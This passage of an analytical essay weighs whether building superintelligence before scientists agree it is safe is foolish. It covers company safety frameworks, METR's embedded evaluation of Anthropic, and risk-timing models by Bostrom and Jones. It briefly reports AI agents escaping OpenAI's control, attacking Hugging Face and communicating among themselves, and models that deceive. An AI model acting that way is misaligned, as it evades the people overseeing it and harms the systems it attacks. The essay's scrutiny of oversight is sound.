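OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the firmest wording. If a model became able to improve AI systems at a "critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version mainly governs when the company may release a model or use it widely internally, not when it must stop training. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop development in some cases, but the framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological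 weapons, not loss of control.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, reasoning that a company that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a looser assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He believes AI can be built safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

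That sentence makes stopping depend on Anthropic's own opinion. It also assumes that building may continue until the company concludes that safety is impossible. Amodei's rule therefore allows a company to carry on while scientists remain undecided, but Hinton thinks nobody should build superintelligence until they conclude that it can be made safe.

### What Anthropic let outsiders see

Outsiders can examine some of the companies' evidence. Google publishes safety reports on its models. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face. Meta released the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its Llama models, so anyone could experiment on them, though outsiders can't learn from the weights what Meta saw during training. The best recent test of this openness is Anthropic's dealings with METR over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

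The speed of that research affects safety because scientists need time to study each generation of models. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month study is as out of date when it appears as a year-long study used to be. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress at about twice the earlier pace.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a less definite private version, which Brinsa (2026) compared with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied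 a factor of 1.97.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR based the longer of its two reports on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

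METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was an index that combines the results of many capability tests into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
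| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| The indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |

With ranges this wide, a best guess of 1.97 is practically the same as 2. Anthropic's public wording in August was defensible as arithmetic, but "about two, and we aren't sure" would have been more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2".

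Even a perfect measurement of the pace might not have settled whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If research is going twice as fast, AI alone would be making it about 1.8 times as fast. If only AI's contribution counts, METR's central guesses put Anthropic slightly below a doubling, and a small increase in either guess would put it above.

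On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met before it had to, but investors and the public had been relying on the August wording for three months.

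### The redacted evidence

Other scientists cannot properly check METR's conclusion. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed in general terms which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

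Anthropic's reason is good. If its records showed which uses of AI had sped up its research the most, publishing them would help every rival go faster, which Hinton would not welcome. But the reason applies much less to safety evidence. A company that discovered how to keep a superintelligence under control would have good reason to want its rivals to copy the method, at least if it cared more about the outcome than about its lead. The two kinds of evidence overlap, though, because a convincing safety case would have to describe how the company trained the system.

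The researchers who saw the evidence didn't reach agreement either. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took from the report that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that a naive extrapolation put AI systems less than a year from improving themselves without human help. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong. Readers who can't see the underlying evidence have little basis for judging how far to trust that extrapolation.

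### Independent evaluation

METR's terms with Anthropic improved during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Under the newer arrangement, which Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's staff have access like that of employees, and METR will publish its findings. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices, using the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

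In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to decline the audit.

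Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is decent evidence that METR can report honestly. But it still lacks authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank supervisor has the legal power to order the bank to change what it does. If METR found that Anthropic was about to train something uncontrollable, it could say so publicly, subject to redaction, but would have to rely on others to act.

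Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would be awkward for the firm to tell them that a leading model was unsafe. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

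Google, Meta and OpenAI made a more general promise on 29 September, when they, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

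An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures, which is useful, especially after a summer in which OpenAI's staff missed their own warning signs. But such an audit would not show that the procedures work on a superintelligence.

### Hinton on the companies' motives

Hinton has several explanations for why the companies have made so little progress on safety. He gave the most familiar one to Rogelberg in an August 2025 interview, which Fortune republished in March 2026: "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits." He said the researchers work on whatever makes them curious, such as how to get a computer to recognise objects in images, and do not begin by asking what humanity's future should be.

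The profit motive can improve safety. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into other companies, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent it. But customers reward the kinds of safety they can notice. A flaw that would only matter in a system much smarter than people would cause no complaints or lost sales until it was too late.

In his 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, Hinton added that companies have a legal duty to try to maximise profits. This overstates the law. American courts give directors wide discretion over how to serve their shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. An Anthropic director could legally vote to delay a model for safety reasons.

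Still, the financial pressure is real. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an article for Channel 4 News, Kennedy (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had yet to make a net profit and had committed to spending about $1 trillion on infrastructure. A company in that position needs its revenue to grow very quickly, and it probably can't sustain that growth with last year's model.

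Competition also limits a company whose managers are sincerely worried. At a conference in New York in late May 2026, Hinton described a "competitive race between companies to make the smartest possible AI", and expected it to lead to systems that aren't nice to people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his view that in such a race, somebody with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it". Somebody who cared about humanity's future would make many different research bets in the hope of finding a better kind of AI. Most of those bets would fail, and a company that made them would fall behind one that had bought more computers.

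His other complaint is that nobody has planned for what happens after superintelligence arrives. At the same conference, he said that "everybody's going for more intelligence" and that hardly anyone was working on making AI care about people. In November he told Kennedy that people were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to "share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

A company's word that its product is safe isn't enough. A firm that would lose a great deal of money by finding its product unsafe is badly placed to judge it, even if everyone who works there is honest. These incentives don't prove that the companies lack a method, since a company could find one or fail to, whatever its motives.

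### The call to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Alex Sobel presented his Bill, Amodei (2026), the head of one of these companies, asked the whole industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents, with greater abilities and no better motives, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

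He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everybody complies.

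Companies can't take the second step entirely by themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Amodei accepted companies would need government help, including antitrust waivers.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). They were under some pressure to do so, since a few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported his accusation and Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. Altman and Musk gave up little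 by agreeing in public, since neither had to slow down until the others did.

Amodei was proposing pacing rather than Hinton's condition, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would then carry on, whether or not scientists had agreed that doing so was safe.

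Amodei's explanation for changing his mind is persuasive, though. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers would have something worthwhile to study during a pause. The same argument supports Hinton's condition, since experiments that are now possible could help scientists reach a consensus.

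Two days later, Hinton told Australia's ABC Radio that the warning was sensible and repeated that it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knew how to control them, Wood reported. By 24 September he was less satisfied. He told The Atlantic that the companies' support was better than nothing but not enough without independent evaluators on the government's side, Ma reported.

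Huxiu, summarising Hinton's October podcast interview, wrote that a developer should not be both athlete and referee. Anthropic's embedded evaluators partly answer this objection, but Anthropic chooses them and can edit their report. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release, which is closer to what Hinton wants. But the tests required the companies' agreement, so a company that expected a bad result could have declined.

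Amodei moved some way towards Hinton in his November essay. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace progress generally. He also said Anthropic had begun following parts of this voluntarily. If lawmakers passed all of it, companies would lose much of their discretion, but the law would still regulate progress towards superintelligence without requiring companies to wait for a scientific consensus on safety.

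### The case for careful developers at the frontier

Amodei argues that a company can warn that superintelligence is dangerous and still help build it, because the size of the risk isn't fixed. In his view, it depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing to hold a model back, so he rejects the picture of building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

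Amodei also argues that a careful company improves its rivals, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He mentions similar effects on customers and the press.

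This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei acknowledges that while a leading company has more influence on the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The two effects can cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Replacing one of them with a careful company whose chance is 5% lowers the overall risk to about 8.3%. But if the newcomer intensifies the race and so raises everyone's risk by a fifth, to 12% for the two rivals and 6% for itself, the overall risk returns to 10%. If the rivals copied its good practices, the risk would fall again. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei's belief that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" is a judgement about what would have happened without Anthropic.

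This argument is also comparative. It could justify joining the race if every other company were worse, but it doesn't show that anyone's method is good enough. The careful company in the example still has at least a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, which no scientist would call safe.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careful work makes today's models safer, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the same approach will work later. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He believes this is not worth it because Anthropic's idea of the top is far too low. He also notes that Amodei admits the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. A company could then accept second place and keep some of its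 good influence while doing less to speed up the field.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the offer of an agreement was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

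Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Hinton told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic at least warned about the dangers, but he wasn't convinced that the company should keep going because China might otherwise get there first. He asked whether a worried researcher would work for the company that cares more about safety and hope it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway".

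Kennedy places Hinton among those who would slow everything down. Amodei wants everybody to slow down too, so the choice is less stark than Kennedy's question suggests. Hinton and Amodei disagree about what a company should do until everybody slows down, and Anthropic has decided to keep building.

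## Whether building without consensus is foolish

Hinton told The Times that building superintelligence now would be very foolish, but he did not compare building with waiting. His conclusion needs that comparison. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Losing control of a superintelligence could be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. No scientific consensus holds that developers can avoid this.
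3. People can wait until there is one, and waiting would cost less than the risk it removes.
4. So building superintelligence now is very foolish.

Hinton's statement contains everything on this list except the premise about waiting.

The premise about losing control is modest, because it requires only that a catastrophe could happen. Its key word is "irreversible". After two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and engineers used the findings to build safer aircraft. People who had lost control of a superintelligence might never get the chance to investigate what went wrong.

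The lack of consensus is well established, but it doesn't by itself show that the risk is high. Scientists can fail to agree that something is safe simply because few have studied it. The argument therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the risk.

The argument relies even more on the premise about waiting. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in five years, and only a superintelligence could work out how to deflect it. Building it would be sensible, even though losing control could still be catastrophic and scientists would still disagree about safety. The premise also depends on research reducing the risk in the meantime. If it didn't, people would lose the benefits of building sooner and then face the same danger.

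Hinton himself has doubted that people can wait. In June 2025 he told Steven Bartlett that people would not stop developing AI, for much the same reasons he gave in 2023, according to The Singju Post. He was a little more hopeful in September 2026. He told the BBC that countries share an interest in preventing AI from replacing people and so will eventually cooperate, though perhaps too late, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). By November he thought governments might need a serious incident before they regulated AI properly, TechRadar reported in *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*. If waiting really were impossible, it would be wrong to call people foolish for not waiting.

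### Where the 10% to 20% comes from

Hinton has often put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. He told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). The following month he told the BBC that 10% seemed reasonable to him, "but nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (The News International, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning*). His reason is that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are, so there are no earlier cases on which to base an estimate.

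Hinton's estimate also varies. In the BBC interview he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网, yet a headline in El País a month later used that figure. The headline may have shortened a more careful statement, but either way the exact figure is not reliable.

Hinton told Bartlett that he bases his estimate of 10% to 20% partly on people's ingenuity, and on the hope that enough research will show them how to build AI that never wants to harm them. The estimate therefore already allows for the possibility that safety research succeeds in time, and presumably also for futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. Both possibilities lower the estimate, so if Hinton's beliefs are consistent, he must think that building a superintelligence now, before the research is done, carries a higher risk.

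His best-known illustration, which Constantin quoted from the Guardian interview of 13 October, is a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Nearly everyone would refuse to board it, but mostly because another bus will be along soon. A man having a heart attack might well get on if he had no other way to reach a hospital. The comparison introduces, without stating it, the argument's missing premise that waiting does little harm. It also understates the case against the developers in one respect, because bus passengers decide for themselves whether to board, while a handful of companies would be deciding for everybody.

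### Huang's reply and Hinton's answer

Jensen Huang dismissed the estimate as "not grounded on science" on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in an episode released on 23 September. He added that the fact that a scientist made it "doesn't make it scientific". Scribner reported that Huang also called such predictions hurtful, because they could scare young people away from college by convincing them that AI would leave them without jobs. Huang has a great deal to lose from a ban, because his company, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

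Hinton had called the figure a wild guess a month earlier, so he and Huang agree that it isn't science. They disagree about what to do when nobody can calculate the risk. Huang wants people to be "evidence based", by which he seems to mean setting such worries aside until somebody has evidence for a number. Hinton thinks not knowing the risk is itself a reason for caution.

Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The best example is from 2016, when Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. But Hinton has also made large mistakes in the other direction, so his poor record on dates doesn't show that he always exaggerates. TechRadar quotes him as saying that ten years ago he did not believe AI would get as far as it has. According to 凤凰网, he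 once expected the danger to arrive in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer.

Hinton answered on 13 October that he was pointing to a risk rather than making a prediction, which is fair. A fire inspector who reports blocked exits isn't predicting a fire, and a year without one doesn't prove him wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton added that a few years ago AI agents escaping control and communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction, "and it's all happened". The attack on Hugging Face showed that he is right about that, but agents that can break into a company are still far from being able to end humanity.

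Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reported Huang's own forecast of a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. That number isn't based on a calculation either. It covers only about four years, whereas Hinton's covers decades, so both men could be right. According to Constantin, Huang also told Klein that AI laboratories that lack control should not ship their products. This is closer to Hinton's position than their quarrel suggests, although Hinton wants developers to stop at an earlier stage than shipping.

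### How long it is worth waiting

A simple calculation shows what the premise about waiting has to deliver. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if somebody builds a superintelligence now, and *q* the risk if people wait for scientific consensus. Let *d* be the share of superintelligence's value that people lose with each year of delay. Building now gives them a 1 − *p* chance of the full value. Waiting *T* years gives them a better chance, 1 − *q*, of a value that has shrunk to (1 − *d*)ᵀ of what it was. The two options are equally good when

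1 − *p* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)ᵀ.

If *p* is 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range, and *q* and *d* are each 1%, building now is worth 0.90, and building after a consensus would be worth 0.99 if the consensus came at once. Each year of delay reduces the 0.99 by 1%, so it falls to 0.90 after about 9.5 years. Waiting is better than building now only if the consensus comes sooner than that. The 1% values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *q* or *d*.

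| Risk of building now (*p*) | Risk after consensus (*q*) | Value lost per year (*d*) | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 9.5 years |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | 21 years |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 5.4 years |
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 95 years |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 11 months |

Whether Hinton is right therefore depends partly on how quickly scientists could reach a consensus. If they took five years, waiting would be better in most of these cases. If they took thirty, as climate scientists did, waiting would be worse in every case except the one where delay does very little harm. But people could review the research each year and stop waiting if it was making no progress, so they would not have to commit to thirty years at the outset.

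The loss from delay matters more than anything else in the table, and it depends on whose interests count. If humanity could otherwise flourish for millions of years, and people living then matter as much as anyone, the loss from a one-year delay is almost nothing. The right value of *d* is then far below 0.1%, and even waiting a century would be well worthwhile. If only people alive today matter, *d* is much larger, because some of them die every year.

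### When experts disagree about the odds

The table uses a single number for the risk, although experts' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. A reader who is unsure which experts are right can still get a usable answer by averaging the estimates, weighting each by how likely it seems to be right. For example, someone who gives an 80% chance to the sceptics' view that the risk is nil and a 20% chance to the view that it is 50% gets an overall estimate of 10%. Rejecting Hinton's figure therefore requires much more confidence in the sceptics than simply finding them more persuasive.

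Disagreement can also make waiting more valuable, because people might find out who is right. Suppose the risk of building now is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability, and two years of experiments would reveal which. If it turned out to be 1%, people would build. If it turned out to be 19%, they would wait ten more years for research to bring it down to 1%. With *d* at 1%, the value of this plan is

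0.99² × (0.99 + 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.92,

compared with 0.90 for building at once. If everybody knew that the risk was exactly 10% and that two years of research would not change it, the same two years would lower the value to 0.88.

The argument for waiting works only if the experiments can settle the question. If experts would disagree just as much in 2040, waiting would provide no information. Averaging also doesn't make the argument work for a reader who is confident, after considering the other side, that the risk is around 1%. If each year of delay means a 1% loss, that reader should wait no more than about a year.

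### The people who would die in the meantime

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed case against long delays, although his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to make people worry about the subject. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it.

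He begins by comparing building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once and otherwise provides such medicine, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

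This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. In any case, Hinton is not asking that superintelligence never be built, so Bostrom's models of when to build it are more relevant.

In the simplest of these, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed share each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying at a constant rate. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save fewer expected life-years than people would lose by waiting. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about one month, and if it starts at 20%, about three years. In both cases people would launch with a risk of nearly 10% remaining, which Hinton wouldn't accept.

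These waits are so short partly because Bostrom simplifies the death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes that one in 40 of them, or 2.5%, dies every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is only 0.75% of a population of 8.3 billion, because most people are young enough to be very unlikely to die soon. With 0.75% in the same formula, the best wait is about five and a half years for a starting risk of 10%, and eight and a half for 20%. The remaining risk at launch would be about 3%. In practice the best waits would be slightly shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

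Even with that correction, a planner who followed the formula would launch at a 3% risk of extinction. No consensus of scientists would call that safe, so the launch would come before Hinton's condition was met. Anyone who wants to wait longer has to dispute another part of the model.

The most obvious objection to Bostrom's surgery comparison is that it considers only people now alive. Humanity carries on when one patient dies in surgery, but a failed superintelligence could also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom leaves this out deliberately. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that important factors not covered there would affect which timeline was best overall. In 2003 he had argued that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*,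 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless considers the new paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the surgery comparison without its qualifications to support going faster.

Giving the living extra weight is reasonable. Most people care more about saving a sick child than about making it possible for a child to be born in the year 3000. But many also want their grandchildren to have descendants, and would be horrified to gain a few centuries of life by risking the existence of everyone who might come after them. A person can therefore consider extinction worse than the eight billion deaths it would involve without holding an unusual moral theory.

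The medical benefits may also arrive more slowly than they do in the model. Bostrom points out that treatments discovered by AI systems just short of superintelligence would have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. Cures designed by a superintelligence might need trials too, though perhaps shorter ones. Some of the benefits may not require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch if people became confident that other medical progress would soon cut ageing-related decline by 90%. Hinton's condition leaves developers free to work on medical AI that isn't superintelligent.

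None of this helps someone who is dying now. In Bostrom's model, the old, the sick and the poor gain most from building superintelligence quickly, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives priority to the worst off has a reason to listen to them. Hinton, at 78, is among those with the most to gain, but he still wants to wait.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then pause before full deployment. He thinks researchers would learn most about safety in the first weeks or months after they had the finished system. This is a good reason not to spend the whole pause on weak models. But the advice also assumes that developers can contain a newly built superintelligence while they study it, and OpenAI could not contain much weaker agents in July 2026. Hinton also objects to building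 superintelligence, not just to deploying it.

### Trading extinction for economic growth

The economist Charles Jones studied a different reward, higher incomes. In the basic model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can switch AI off at any time, keeping the gains and ending the risk.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra income is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. Jones compares the two by measuring the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In a rich country today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should stop when the value reaches ten, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk.

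The result depends on how quickly this happens. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being (log utility), the value of a year of life rises slowly. It equals 6 + ln(*x*) when incomes have multiplied by *x*, and reaches ten when *x* is e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the acceptable risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about a third. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, which many economists find at least as realistic, society should stop after about four and a half years, when incomes would be 57% higher and the total risk would be about 4%.

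Jones found that society should tolerate much more risk if AI also helps people live longer. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life directly offset the risk of dying early. Bostrom's numbers are so high for the same reason. Someone who thinks superintelligence would mainly bring wealth should be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

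| Calculation | Can waiting make AI safer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, log utility | No | Run AI for 40 years, with a 33% total risk |
| Jones, extra income loses value faster | No | Run it for about 4.5 years, with a 4% total risk |
| Bostrom, now or never | No | Build if the risk is below 97% |
| Bostrom, risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth a year | Yes | Wait about a month |
| The same, with today's actual death rate | Yes | Wait about five and a half years |

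In Jones's basic model, a pause only reduces exposure to the danger, because the risk stays at 1% a year whatever researchers do. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model so that pauses can make AI safer. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the new results include cases in which some pause is best. In an earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also noticed that selfish people should accept more risk than that, even if they want to survive, because they would enjoy the benefits themselves and would not care about the loss of future generations.

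Jones later estimated, in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. A country willing to pay that much should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid a 10% risk. A few years without superintelligence may also well cost less than people assume, because they would still have the AI they already have.

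### If somebody less careful builds it first

Waiting is less attractive if others don't wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another developer builds a superintelligence at the 10% risk anyway. Waiting then lowers the risk to 1% only half the time, so the average chance of success falls from 0.99 to 0.945, and the break-even wait falls from 9.5 years to about 4.9. The 50% is illustrative, like *q* and *d*.

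This calculation assumes that the rival finishes at the end of the wait, so everyone bears the full delay as well as the risk. If the rival built immediately, that half of the cases would have no delay and the same outcome as if the first developer had gone ahead. The break-even wait would go back to 9.5 years, so a rival who would take the same risk at the same time gives a developer no reason to hurry.

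A more reckless rival can make building now the better choice. If the rival's risk is 20% and the careful developer's is 10%, waiting has an average chance of success of (0.80 + 0.99) / 2, or 0.895, even before counting any harm from delay. Building now has a 0.90 chance, so the careful developer should go first. This is essentially Amodei's case for staying at the frontier.

But his case depends on the unstated assumption that going first would prevent the rival from building or make the rival's system harmless. If the rival would still build half the time at a 20% risk, humanity's chance of surviving both attempts is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, which is worse than the 0.90 chance if the careful developer waits. So the careful developer needs a superintelligence that is both safe and able to stop other people's superintelligences, perhaps in other countries and against their governments' wishes.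 A system with that much power would be much closer to what Hinton fears than to Anthropic's products.

The argument is also about each company's choice, whereas Hinton told The Times that *humanity* would be very foolish. Humanity includes every rival. Two companies might each reasonably go ahead because they expect the other to, and still do something foolish together. A company can use the threat of a rival to excuse its own decision, but that threat is also a good reason for both to ask for a rule that binds them. Whether any rule could bind builders abroad is a separate problem.

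### Objections to precaution

Hinton's argument is a form of precautionary reasoning, roughly the principle that people should avoid a possible catastrophe even before scientists have proved that the danger is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of this principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Waiting to build superintelligence could also be catastrophic if a pandemic arrived that only a superintelligence could have stopped.

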